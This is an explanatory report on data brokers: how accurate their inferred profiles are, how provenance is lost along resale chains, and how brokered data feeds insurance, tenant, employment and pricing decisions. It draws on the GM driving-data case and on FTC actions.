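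The volunteers were mostly under 45 and may have misremembered what they had bought. Some errors may also have come from matching Facebook accounts to the wrong person in a broker's file. Venkatadri and colleagues thought such mismatches were rare because Facebook matched on email addresses and phone numbers. But Truthset later estimated that only about half of the links between email and postal addresses are right, so mismatches may have been common.

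### Whose profiles are wrong

Error rates differ between groups of people. Kaplan and his co-authors bought birth years from Experian for 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic voters and the same mix of ages in each group. They gave Experian only names and addresses, then compared its data with the voter register. They counted an age as correct if it was within a year.

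| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Among the voters Experian matched, it had the wrong age for about 21% of white and 31% of Hispanic people. The gaps remained after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the poverty rate of the postcode. Accuracy also varied with poverty. Experian had the right age for 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest postcodes and 67% of white voters in the least poor. The test covers only age in one marketing service, and Experian did not need to infer age for people whose date of birth it had.

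Income matters for other brokers too. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, ran five field tests with 15 brokers. People with higher incomes, degrees or their own homes were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be right. The researchers link this to time spent online and the number of devices people own, since poorer people leave brokers less data. In slides on the work, Neumann and Tucker suggest that inaccurate data may be a bigger concern than privacy for people on low incomes.

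### Recent evidence

Tests of current products are scarce. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) was published in November 2026 but uses data from 2019 and 2020. LiveRamp and another company, Kochava, had linked voter records to phones for a polling firm with which both researchers were associated. The firm had also surveyed some of the phones' users, so the researchers could compare the age group and gender each person reported with those in the linked voter record. Age group and gender both agreed in 21.8% of 119 LiveRamp links, and in 23.6% of the Kochava links that the company had labelled as matching an individual.

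Some of these agreements are luck. With five age groups and two genders, a link to the wrong person agrees about 10% of the time. If x is the share of links that lead to the right person, then for Kochava

0.236 = x + 0.10 × (1 − x),

which gives x = 0.15. The same calculation gives about 13% for LiveRamp. A voter's age and gender are observed facts and usually correct, but after a bad link they describe the owner of the wrong phone. The LiveRamp sample is small and consists only of phones that happened to appear in both files, so 13% is a rough figure.

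AI models may infer traits more accurately. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system that infers traits from the data on a person's phone. Users rated 48.8% of its inferences accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The researchers expect a large online service to do better because it has far more data and computing power. A broker with a few records about each person may not do better.

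### What errors do to comparisons

A model can look accurate and still produce a segment that is mostly wrong. Suppose 10% of people have a trait. The broker's model flags 70% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 90% of the people who do not (its specificity). These are the numbers behind the medium cut-off in the earlier example. For 1,000 people, they give:

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
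|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 flagged people have the trait, so about 56% of those flagged do not. The model wrongly flags only one in ten people without the trait, but there are nine times as many people without it as with it. If just 1% of people had the trait, about 93% of those flagged would not have it.

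The mistakes also make the trait look less important than it is. Suppose 15% of people planning to move accept a broadband offer, against 5% of everyone else, a difference of 10 percentage points. Of the people flagged as movers, 43.75% are actually planning to move, so about 9.4% accept the offer (5 + 10 × 0.4375). Of the people not flagged, 3.6% are planning to move, so about 5.4% accept. An analyst who compares the two groups would find a difference of only 4 points.

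Collecting more records would not help, because the flagged group would still include both movers and non-movers. An analyst who knew the model's sensitivity and specificity could correct the estimate, but the tests described above mostly measure hit rates. Sensitivity is hard to test because brokers do not list the people they think lack a trait.

This calculation assumes that wrongly flagged people accept the offer as often as other non-movers do, and that movers the model missed accept it as often as movers it found. This may well be false. Heavy internet users visit more websites of every kind, so a model based on browsing may wrongly flag more of them, and they may also be keener on broadband offers. Suppose that moving house has no effect on acceptance, and that 5% of people accept, except among the 90 wrongly flagged people, of whom 12% accept. The flagged group's rate is then (70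 × 5 + 90 × 12)/160 = 8.9%, and the other group's is 5%. The difference is again about 4 points, although moving has no effect. If wrongly flagged people were less keen than average, the errors could hide a real effect.

Brokers have worse data on poorer people, so their errors are likely to correlate with any outcome that depends on money. Removing people whose trait is unknown does not solve this. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on measuring whether online advertisements reach different groups equally, warns that inferred labels distort such measurements. It also warns that leaving out users whose gender Google lists as "unknown" may exclude poorer and non-binary people.

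### Why advertisers put up with errors

An advertiser can profit from a segment that is mostly wrong, as long as it is better than a random audience and does not cost too much. According to an opinion piece in the trade publication AdExchanger, nearly all marketing data is less than 20% accurate. The piece gives the example of a mailing list of motorcycle enthusiasts, which may pay for itself even if only 15% of the people on it love motorcycles.

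Whether targeting saves money depends on the type of advertisement. In the 2019 paper, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield estimated that a thousand banner advertisements cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it. If 26.5% of an untargeted audience and 59% of a targeted one are men of the right age, reaching a thousand such men costs $6.30 without targeting and $7.12 with it. For video advertisements, which cost much more to show, the same calculation gives about $45 without targeting and $32 with it. Paying more for data may not help. Tucker's later work found no link between the price of data and its accuracy, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*.

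At these prices, showing a banner to the wrong person wastes less than half a cent of the advertiser's money, and the advertiser can stop buying if the campaign's overall sales disappoint. A landlord or insurer decides about one person at a time. If the flag is wrong, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and a landlord who turned down a good tenant will probably never find out. If 44% of the people in a segment have a trait that only 10% of the population has, the segment would be useful to most advertisers, but a landlord who rejected everybody in it would be wrong about more than half of them.

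Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, told The Record in 2024 that the company's inferences are "informed guesses". He worried much less about wrong guesses in advertising than in health and financial decisions, and hoped that nobody would lose benefits or credit because of them. But the companies that receive the data decide how to use it, and insurers use some of it to set prices.

Other brokers reply that their own data are better. Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* cites a Truthset study as confirming the company's lead in accuracy. The study appears to be Truthset's test of links between email and postal addresses, although Experian gives 51% as the share of links that were wrong, not right. A lead on that test would mean that Experian finds the right household more often, but it would not show that its guesses about the household are correct.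 Experian's traits did have the lowest share of entirely wrong answers in the Facebook test, at 21.8%, but that figure is based on only 55 ratings.

Neumann told The Record that in 2024 many brokers' profiles were no better than those he had tested eight years earlier.

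## How the origin of data is lost on the way to a model

A company that finds a wrong trait in a profile it has bought needs to know where the trait came from before anyone can correct it at the source. Often it cannot find out, because the data came through a resale chain, the series of companies between the first collector and the final user. Each company in the chain passed on what its customers would pay for and left out much of the rest.

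### One record in four hands

This example is invented, but its steps resemble practices that regulators and reporters have described. A man with no children is in a toy shop, buying a present for his niece. His phone has a weather app that contains another company's code, and he once let the app use his location for local forecasts. The code records the phone's advertising ID, its coordinates and the time, and the company that wrote the code knows which app the data came from.

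That company sells the signal to a location aggregator, which pools signals from many suppliers. The file includes the app's name but not the wording of the permission request. Instead, the seller promises in the contract that it obtained the data lawfully. The aggregator throws out signals that look faulty and sells the rest to a profile broker as rows of advertising IDs, coordinates and times. The profile broker notices several visits to toy shops, marks the phone's owner as a parent of young children, and matches the phone to an email address. A company that wants to predict who will buy life insurance then uploads its customers' hashed email addresses and gets back a column headed "parent of young children", with a "yes" for this man.

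| Provenance entry | Embedded code to aggregator | Aggregator to profile broker | Profile broker to model builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collector | App's name kept | Dropped | Missing |
| Date | Time of visit kept | Kept | Dropped; only the delivery date remains |
| Method | Clear from the coordinates | Clear from the coordinates | Dropped; a guess looks like a fact |
| Consent | Dropped, with a promise in its place | Missing | Missing |
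| Earlier sellers | None yet | Code's maker dropped | Aggregator dropped |
| Processing | None yet | Filtering not recorded | Matching and guess not recorded |
| Permitted uses | Seller's terms | Aggregator's own terms | Broker's own terms |

The life insurance model would treat this "yes" the same as one from a parent who had ticked a box in a survey. If the man complained, the company could refer him only to the profile broker.

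Brokers can include the name of the source app when they sell location data. The FTC's 2024 complaint *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* alleged that the broker received app names with the location data it bought, but that the raw data it sold typically contained only an advertising ID, coordinates and a time. Yet Mobilewalla did supply app names, including that of the gay dating app Grindr, when it searched its records for the movements of particular phones on a client's behalf. Venntel, which sells location data to government contractors, includes the app's name in its product. An app's name takes up almost no space, and companies evidently keep it when a customer wants it. Some customers may want it more for what it reveals about the phone's owner than for checking the source.

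In 2020 Martin Gundersen, a reporter for the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, installed several apps on a phone and then used European data protection law to ask one company after another what data it held on him and where that data had gone. Cox describes the replies in *How an ICE Contractor Tracks Phones Around the World*. Sygic, which makes navigation apps, named two location companies, Complementics and Predicio. Gravy Analytics said it obtained data from both and had given Gundersen's data to its subsidiary Venntel, which said it had passed the data to commercial customers. The spreadsheets from Complementics, Gravy and Venntel all contained the same identifier for the app that had produced the data. Sygic still replied that it was "not clear" its app was the source, and that if it was, its partners had broken their contracts.

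### What brokers do to a record

Merging records is the most common way their origin is lost. A broker that gets contact details from 20 sources wants to sell one phone number per person. If its database has a field for the number but none for the supplier, nobody can later work out which source the number came from. An extra field would solve the problem for phone numbers, but a profile with several hundred facts would need several hundred extra fields. If five sources supplied the same fact, its extra field would have to list all five.

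When a person moves, a data broker may overwrite the old address and its date, which erases the history of that fact. If a company trains a model on the broker's file in June and an auditor requests the same file in December, the auditor will get different data and may find no trace of the value the model learned from. Storage costs are a weak justification for overwriting. Mobilewalla advertised more than five years of stored location data, and its chief executive boasted in an email of compression methods that made long storage cheap. The company kept old locations because they helped it work out people's home addresses, which it could sell.

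Inference replaces what a company observed with what it concluded. Gravy Analytics sold over 1,100 segments, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, and one of its products listed every segment attached to a given phone. Phones seen at toy shops and children's events could end up in the segment "Stay-at-Home Parents". A buyer of the list would get the label without the visits, and so could not tell if they all took place in the week before Christmas. Mobilewalla made similar inferences about race. In June 2020 it published figures on the racial make-up of people protesting against the killing of George Floyd, based partly on which places of worship their phones had visited. An employee's email gave the reasoning that people at African-American churches are probably Black. Anyone given only the percentages could not have judged that assumption.

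Replacing identifiers with hashes makes data harder to trace but does little to hide the person. An auditor with only a hashed email address cannot write to its owner, and cannot ask a shop whether it ever had that customer unless the shop hashes its own list in exactly the same way. Some companies use their own codes instead. Venntel typically replaced the advertising ID with a "Venntel ID" in its search tools, but also offered a tool that converted one into the other. A paying customer could therefore identify the phone, while an outsider with only the Venntel ID could not have matched it to an app developer's records.

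### What sellers keep from buyers

Brokers buy from one another, which lengthens the chain and can make bad data look well supported. Suppose three suppliers give a broker the same address for a person, and each supplier is wrong one time in five. If they collected the address independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them bought it from the third, the chance is 20%. The broker sees three matching addresses in both cases, and without provenance records it cannot tell which percentage applies.

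Contracts between brokers often limit what the buyer may do with the data, but later buyers are not parties to them and have no right to see them. Complementics told Cox that Gravy had promised not to share Complementics' data, directly or indirectly, with American intelligence, immigration or law enforcement agencies. Gravy nevertheless gave Gundersen's data to Venntel, whose business is supplying the public sector. Venntel told NRK that it had not shared his data with ICE or CBP, the American immigration and border agencies, so Gravy may have kept its promise in his case. Gundersen could not check this, and Complementics probably could not either. A contract can also forbid a reseller to name its supplier, in which case the reseller would have to break that contract to tell its own customers where the data came from.

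Trade secrecy gives brokers another reason not to disclose their sources. In American law, a trade secret is broadly information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A list of suppliers may well qualify, since a customer who saw it could buy from the suppliers directly. This is a fair objection to publishing the list, but a weak one to showing it to a regulator, who can keep it confidential, and weaker still to telling one person the source of one fact about themselves. Brokers have still resisted official requests. Cox quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who said in 2020 that Venntel had "stonewalled Congress for months" over the sources of the data it sold to government agencies.

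### The 2014 study and what has changed

The Federal Trade Commission's study of nine companies, including Acxiom, Datalogix and the people-search company Intelius, is still the fullest official attempt to trace data between brokers, though it describes the industry of about 2012. It showed how often brokers supplied data to one another. It also concluded that people had little chance of learning how a broker had obtained their data, because they would have to retrace its path from one broker to the next.

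The FTC (2014) therefore asked Congress to make marketing brokers disclose "the names and/or categories" of their sources, so that people could correct errors with the original source. But a broker could have complied by listing only a category such as "retailers", which would not tell people where to send a correction. For people-search sites, the agency recommended a stricter rule requiring them to disclose the original sources. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

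Later evidence confirms that these layers still exist. The Gravy complaint describes suppliers that may themselves buy from other suppliers, from advertising markets or from apps. Outsiders still learn most about a chain when something goes wrong. *More Data Types More Problems* (Lovato, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers could map the sources and customers of ChoicePoint, an American broker, only because its sale of thousands of people's records to identity thieves caused a scandal that exposed its business. Similarly, in January 2025 a hacker took some of Gravy's files, which appeared to contain data from thousands of apps. According to The Record, Gravy told Norway's data protection authority that any personal data in the files probably concerned users of "third-party services that supply this data".

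The beginning of the chain has changed more than the middle. In the 2014 study, the first collector was typically a shop or a county office that knew it was handing over records, whereas an app developer may not know. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Apps That Are Spying on Your Location*, quotes press reports on the Gravy files, according to which much of the collection took place through the advertising system, probably without the app developers' knowledge. In August 2026 the digital rights group EFF (2026) reported that some advertising companies' code automatically feeds users' locations into systems that location brokers draw on. Even a developer who signs a contract with a broker may know only the first buyer. The man behind a weather app on Gundersen's phone told Cox that it was "practically impossible" for him to know every later recipient. Tracing such data back to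 the first collector may therefore lead to someone who cannot answer questions about it.

### Why consent does not cover later buyers

Consent is permission for a particular company to do a particular thing. Lovato and colleagues list the usual conditions for valid consent: people must understand what they agree to, agree freely and deliberately, and authorise a specific course of action. To check whether companies are keeping to that course, people would have to be able to follow their data, and the researchers say that nobody in the United States can. The man in the toy shop authorised local forecasts, but he made no decision about the aggregator, whose name he never saw, or about life insurance.

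The Gravy complaint contains several real examples. One supplier showed Gravy the screen on which an app asked people for their location. The screen began "Let's get you some cash" and explained that the app would use the location to show nearby shops and offers, but it did not mention sale to data brokers. Another supplier said its users had agreed to marketing, advertising, modelling and analytics, but Gravy passed their data to Venntel to sell for government purposes. A third said people had agreed to the transfer of their data to "named 3rd-parties". Gravy knew it was not one of the companies named but kept using the data.

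Better wording on consent forms would not solve the problem. *Data Brokers and European Digital Legislation* explains why it is difficult to meet European law's requirement that consent be informed. German data protection authorities have argued that when a person agrees to the sale of their address, neither the person nor the trader knows who will buy it later. A form could say "and our partners", which would cover any buyer without telling the person who the buyers are. It could instead list every possible recipient, but when Belgium's authority considered an advertising industry consent system that did roughly this, it found that reading all the disclosures would take people a disproportionate amount of time.

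Sygic's apps asked Gundersen to accept terms about personalised advertising, according to Hackread's *Norweigian researcher exposes how a US firm collected his location data*. Whatever those terms permitted, he probably could not have learned from them about Venntel, which received his data three sales later.

### What a buyer can check

The cheapest check is a warranty, the seller's contractual promise that it may lawfully sell the data. If the promise is false, the buyer can sue. But the seller may know no more than the buyer, because it may be relying on a similar promise from its own supplier. Mobilewalla typically accepted vague assurances that a sale complied with the law. From 2020 it also required suppliers to certify each year that they had people's consent, but the FTC alleged that it had no procedure for verifying the certificates. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to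 Aid Public Comment* on the Gravy case, the agency said that contract terms without additional safeguards are not enough to protect people's privacy.

Some buyers send questionnaires. Gravy asked its suppliers how they obtained consent, and one replied only about its European users. Another said that its apps asked for consent wherever the rules required it, without saying where that was. Gravy continued to use data from both. A questionnaire can be useful only if the buyer is prepared to drop a supplier that does not answer it.

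A buyer can also audit a sample of the sources. Mobilewalla reviewed the privacy disclosures of three to five apps per supplier, although some suppliers collected data from thousands. If 10% of a supplier's apps fail to tell users that they share locations, a buyer who checks five at random has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of finding no problem. With 30 apps, the chance falls to about 4%. Even a large sample can miss problems, because the supplier provides the list of apps and can leave some out, and an app can change its disclosures later. Mobilewalla checked once, before signing the contract. Auditing the apps also cannot show that a given record came from an app on the list.

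A prospective client of Mobilewalla ran an audit and found an app that did not name Mobilewalla as a possible recipient of its users' data. The client asked for this to be fixed. A Mobilewalla employee wrote in an email that if the client wanted specific consents from Americans, "This deal is dead." The client did not go ahead, but Mobilewalla kept using the app's data and did not raise the problem with the supplier. A careful buyer can thus protect itself without improving the data that others receive.

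Planted test records are better at exposing undisclosed sales. The buyer, or a researcher, invents a person with an email address and phone number that exist nowhere else, enters the details at the start of the chain, and watches where they turn up. The study of insurance forms by Vekaria and colleagues used invented people in this way, and Gundersen in effect used his own phone as a test record. If the record turns up in a broker's file, a path from the source to the broker must exist. The method cannot identify the companies in between, and Gundersen got their names only because European law obliged them to answer him. A record that never turns up proves little, since the broker may have filtered it out or failed to match it. To plant a record, the buyer must also know where the chain begins, which is often what it is trying to find out.

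### Tools for keeping the record

Several tools aim to keep provenance attached to data so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. The simplest is the datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In it, the dataset's makers record why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, how they distribute and maintain it, and what legal and ethical questions it raises. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, note that people fill in datasheets by hand, usually within a single organisation. A datasheet also describes the dataset as a whole, so even a truthful one would not show which app had reported the toy shop visits.

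For individual records, companies need a shared format. The World Wide Web Consortium, the industry body that sets web standards, publishes one called PROV. It represents provenance as links between things, activities and the parties responsible for them. In PROV, the label "parent of young children" would link to the activity "inference from shop visits", which would link to the location rows it used and to the profile broker that carried it out. The rows would link back to the aggregator, the code and the app. Software at any company could read the chain if every company had written its part.

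Singh and colleagues propose decision provenance, which goes beyond the history of the data to record the whole sequence around an automated decision: the inputs and where they came from, the models that processed them, the organisations involved, and what happened as a result. Programmers can add code to an application to log chosen events, which gives useful detail but misses whatever they did not think of. Alternatively, the operating system or platform can log every data flow automatically, which misses less but produces enormous records and covers only that system. The logs can also trigger action while a system is running. For example, an insurer's software could reject any input that has expired or that came through an untrusted supplier.

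*Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) proposes something similar for personal data, which would include tracking who has access as the data move between companies. According to the paper, this would help regulators, although they might see only how companies claim to handle the data.

The American trade in insurance leads already has a working form of provenance record. Services such as TrustedForm keep evidence that a person agreed to marketing calls, and a seller can pass this evidence on with the lead. But these services also capture details from visitors who never submit the form and so have not given consent.

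All these tools depend on every seller in the chain to write an honest entry. If the profile broker refuses to say how it decided that the man was a parent, the model builder can still complete a datasheet, but under "collection" it can put only the broker's name and the date of purchase. It can use PROV, but the links will end at the broker. Automatic logging will begin only when the file reaches the model builder's own servers. None of these records would lead back to the toy shop. A broker that invented an entry would also be hard to catch, because a secure log can show only that nobody has altered an entry since it was made. Singh and colleagues note that the companies in a chain may have competing interests, and that a provenance record can expose the company that keeps it to serious consequences, although it can also help a company show that it did nothing wrong.

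Some sellers may be unable to say where their data came from, even if they are willing. When an Austrian asked an address publisher where it had obtained their data, the company claimed to know only that one address came from a change of residence.

Even so, a model builder is better off keeping its own records. If a regulator later finds that the broker sold data unlawfully, the builder can look up which models used the data and which decisions depended on it. For example, the FTC's order against Gravy required the company to tell customers who had received its location data in the previous three years that the agency thought they should delete it, strip it of identifying details or make it non-sensitive. A customer that had merged the data into a larger table without noting the source would have had trouble doing any of these.

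The missing entries can be obtained only if someone has the power to demand them. The Gravy order requires Gravy to assess each supplier within 30 days of a data-sharing agreement, keep records of the answers, and stop using location data for which people have not given consent. Such orders bind only the companies named in them. *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) reports that the FTC told a data company to stop selling data on visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, but that little prevents others from selling such data.

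A powerful buyer can also insist on knowing where data came from. Freddie Mac, the government-backed company that buys and guarantees American mortgages, began in 2013 to publish data on individual loans going back to 1999. A common explanation for the 2008 financial crisis had been a lack of information about the loans inside mortgage securities. Zook and Spangler (2022), in *A Crisis of Data?*, doubt that more data would have prevented the crisis. They list the files' fields, which include the names of the company that sold the loan and the company that collects the payments. For the first quarter of 2008 alone, the files cover more than 420,000 mortgages. Although they do not record where every fact about a borrower came from, they show that an industry can keep a seller's name attached to hundreds of thousands of records. A lender that wants Freddie Mac's money has to supply the information,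 but a firm building a model from brokered data is usually one customer among many, and the broker can do without it, as Mobilewalla did.

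## What decision systems inherit from brokered data

When an insurer, landlord or employer bases decisions on brokered data, those decisions can inherit any error or legal violation from earlier in the resale chain. The best-documented American example is General Motors' sale of driving data, which reached insurers through two brokers. Regulators, reporters and drivers suing the company have described almost every step between the car and the insurance premium. Some of this is still allegation, since GM neither admitted nor denied the federal claims and the drivers' lawsuit has not reached trial.

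### From the car to the driving score

GM launched OnStar in 1996 to connect drivers with emergency help. According to the FTC's complaint, some cars from model year 2015 onwards had an OnStar module that could send far more data. One program on it recorded the car's position every three seconds while the car was on. GM ran the program on about 500,000 vehicles at first and later on about nine million, because a contract with a buyer required it. GM licensed the data to Wejo, a British company, and later to Jacobs, a Texas consultancy, which licensed it to others for purposes such as road planning and advertising analysis. GM approved each of these later recipients. Unlike the app developers who lose track of their users' data after the first sale, it could have told its drivers who all the recipients were, but it did not.

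A second program supplied the insurance data. It ran in cars whose owners had joined Smart Driver, a feature that gave drivers feedback and badges. It logged hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat belt use. Each entry also contained the time, the location, a trip number and the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to the car.

Most buyers enrolled at the dealership, on a screen where a single "I Accept" button covered both Smart Driver and unrelated alerts about matters such as low tyre pressure. Anyone who wanted the alerts had to accept the tracking as well. The final summary listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, filed against GM in 2024, alleges that customers faced over fifty pages of terms and privacy notices, and that dealers' staff often earned commission for signing them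 up.

GM agreed to supply driving data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis in August 2019. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. They received names and addresses along with the driving records. Texas alleges that GM's contracts required the buyers to calculate a "Driving Score" from risk factors GM had developed. The factors included hard braking, sharp turns, speeding, unfastened seat belts and driving late at night. A nurse who works nights could therefore get a worse score than a colleague who works days and drives the same way.

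Insurers paid for access to the scores. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) recounts the drivers' allegations that five of the ten largest insurers were Verisk customers by 2021 and that five of the top ten were LexisNexis customers by 2022.

GM made about $20 million nationwide from the two brokers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026). Texas says GM sold data from over 14 million vehicles. If all of that data went to the two brokers, GM earned roughly $1.40 per vehicle.

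### From the score to the premium

Verisk's and LexisNexis's reports typically covered six months of driving. Kenn Dahl, who drove a Chevrolet Bolt, learned about his report in 2022, when his premium rose by 21% and other insurers also quoted him high prices. An agent told him the reason was his LexisNexis report. Dahl asked for a copy and received 258 pages, 130 of which listed his trips, according to SiliconANGLE's (2024) account of a *New York Times* investigation. MediaPost's *Automakers Share Driving Data With Insurance Companies* adds that the report covered 640 trips and gave each one's start and end times, distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration.

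The Truth About Cars' *Driving Dystopia* reports that seven companies refused to insure a Cadillac owner in Florida. Volvoikar (2026) reports that another driver's premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. These are individual accounts, and premiums can rise for several reasons, so they do not show how much the driving data contributed. But the FTC says that insurers sent many drivers notices blaming a consumer report that contained GM's records.

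The records lacked information that matters for judging a driver. LexisNexis and Verisk used the VIN to link each event to a person, and none of the fields the FTC lists identifies who was at the wheel. An owner's report could therefore include the driving of a spouse, a teenage child or a mechanic. The records also did not explain why someone had braked. One Corvette owner said his premium went up after he took the car to a track day, where hard braking is normal.

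The car's location might have shown that he was on a racetrack. GM sold LexisNexis the locations of driving events, including where drivers switched off the ignition, and so where they parked. These locations could reveal visits to clinics and churches. LexisNexis did not use them in its ratings, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations.

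Drivers could not have learned this from GM's privacy notice for Californians, which denied that the company sold their location or behaviour data. When CalPrivacy asked GM in late 2023 how it used and disclosed driving data, GM did not mention its sales to the two brokers. The *New York Times* exposed the sales on 11 March 2024, and GM stopped supplying the brokers that month.

### What the regulators ordered

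The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in January 2026 and lasts 20 years. It bans GM from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies and recalls. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can't use another button like the one for Smart Driver. If the request for consent names only categories of recipients, it must link to a current list of the companies.

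GM must delete most of the driving data it already holds, unless drivers agree that it may keep them, and must ask the companies it supplied to do the same. It may not share more data with any of those companies until that company confirms that it has received the request, but the company does not have to confirm that it has deleted anything.

California's May 2026 settlement, which needed court approval, includes $12.75 million in civil penalties and a similar five-year ban. GM must ask LexisNexis and Verisk to delete the data, and must report its own privacy assessments to the state. The penalty is less than GM earned from the sales, but it covers only the hundreds of thousands of Californians affected. That is more than $12 per person, about nine times the roughly $1.40 GM earned per vehicle.

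GM's sales of driving data did not raise Californian drivers' premiums, probably because the state prohibits insurers from using such data to set prices. This rule protected drivers who did not know that GM was selling their data, even while GM was misleading the state's privacy regulator.

The terms the two governments announced do not refund drivers elsewhere for higher premiums, so drivers who want compensation have to sue. In April 2026 the federal court in Georgia let most of their claims go ahead, including claims against LexisNexis and Verisk under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026).

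### Driving data from unrelated apps

Insurers can also get driving data without a connected car. In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and Arity, a data company that Allstate founded. The state alleged that Arity paid developers to put its tracking code into apps, including the family location app Life360, and collected data on more than 45 million Americans this way. The code used the phone's location and motion sensors to work out how the phone's owner drove. As in the GM case, the alleged purpose was to help Allstate and other insurers decide whom to cover and at what price.

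Driving data from a phone are harder to link to a driver than data from a car. A car's records at least belong to a known vehicle, whereas a phone records hard braking even when its owner is a passenger in a taxi. The software has to infer who is driving, and an insurer that receives only a score cannot check that inference.

Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that a Texas judge found in April 2025 that Allstate and Arity lacked a sufficient presence in Texas for the state to sue them there. The court did not rule on the practice itself.

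### Tenants and job applicants

Landlords commonly buy reports that combine an applicant's credit history with criminal and eviction records. In October 2023 the credit bureau TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million for renters and a penalty for the rest, to settle a case brought by the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The agencies alleged that the subsidiary's reports listed some eviction cases more than once, gave wrong outcomes, and included records that courts had sealed. A landlord who sees one case listed three times may well conclude that the applicant has faced eviction three times.

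The subsidiary got its court records from other companies. According to the agencies, it did not name these suppliers to renters who asked to see their files. A renter could therefore get a mistake corrected in one report while the supplier went on selling the same wrong record to other screening companies.

Background checks on job applicants have the matching problems described earlier, and a wrong match can attach a stranger's criminal record to an applicant. In 2015 the CFPB acted against General Information Services and its affiliate e-Backgroundchecks.com, two of the largest American providers of such checks. It found that they did not consistently require employers to supply applicants' middle names and had no written procedures for researching people with common names. Criminal court records often lack a Social Security number, so two people called James Smith may be hard to tell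 apart without a middle name. The companies had to pay $10.5 million to affected applicants and a $2.5 million penalty.

### Prices for one person

A shop that uses brokered data to choose prices may never turn anyone away, so its customers have little reason to suspect a mistake. Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to decide which price or offer to show them. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey, to describe the pricing services they offered. In initial findings published in January 2025, FTC staff reported that the companies they studied had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothes shops, and that the tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements.

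In a hypothetical example from the staff, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. The childless man in the toy shop, whom a broker had marked as a parent, would see them too, without knowing that other shoppers saw cheaper ones first. The findings describe what the tools can do but do not establish how often people pay more because of them.

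New York passed a law in 2025 that requires most businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It took effect that November, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from a retailers' group. The law does not require businesses to disclose which data the algorithm used or where the data came from. In 2026 the California Attorney General listed surveillance pricing among the subjects of its investigative sweeps. California's ban on using driving data in car insurance goes further than New York's disclosure requirement, but it covers only one industry.

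### Why an explanation stops at the score

A feature-importance score shows how much each input raised or lowered a model's result for one person, usually compared with an average person. Take the invented premium from the first section, which includes $40 for each instance of hard braking per 100 miles. If the average driver has three instances and this driver's file lists six, the explanation will show that hard braking added 40 × (6 − 3) = $120. If the correct figure is two, the contribution should have been 40 × (2 − 3) = −$40, a reduction because the driver brakes hard less often than average.

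Real explanations often give less detail than this, because the input is itself the output of another company's model. An insurer that buys a driving score may use it as a single number. It can then cite "driving score" in its explanation but not "hard braking", because only the broker's model used the braking data. To find the cause, a driver would need an explanation of the score from the broker, the list of events behind it, and an account from GM of how it recorded them. Similarly, a tenant who learns that "address history" counted against them cannot tell whether this means frequent moves, an eviction case at an old address, or the address of somebody with the same name.

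### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act goes somewhat further than such explanations by giving people rights against the company that supplied the report. It covers the use of data to decide whether somebody qualifies for things such as credit, insurance or a job, but not the use of data for marketing. Francis notes that the Act applies to data brokers when they act as consumer reporting agencies or supply information to one.

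| Duty | Who owes it | What a GM driver could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when a report leads to a refusal or a higher price, and name the agency that supplied it | Insurer | The name LexisNexis or Verisk |
| Show people their files on request and, in general, the sources | Reporting agency | The list of driving events, and GM's name |
| Use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" | Reporting agency | Grounds to sue if carelessness led to a wrong report |
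| Investigate a dispute, normally within 30 days, and delete what proves wrong or impossible to verify | Reporting agency, with the company that supplied the data | Removal of a false entry |

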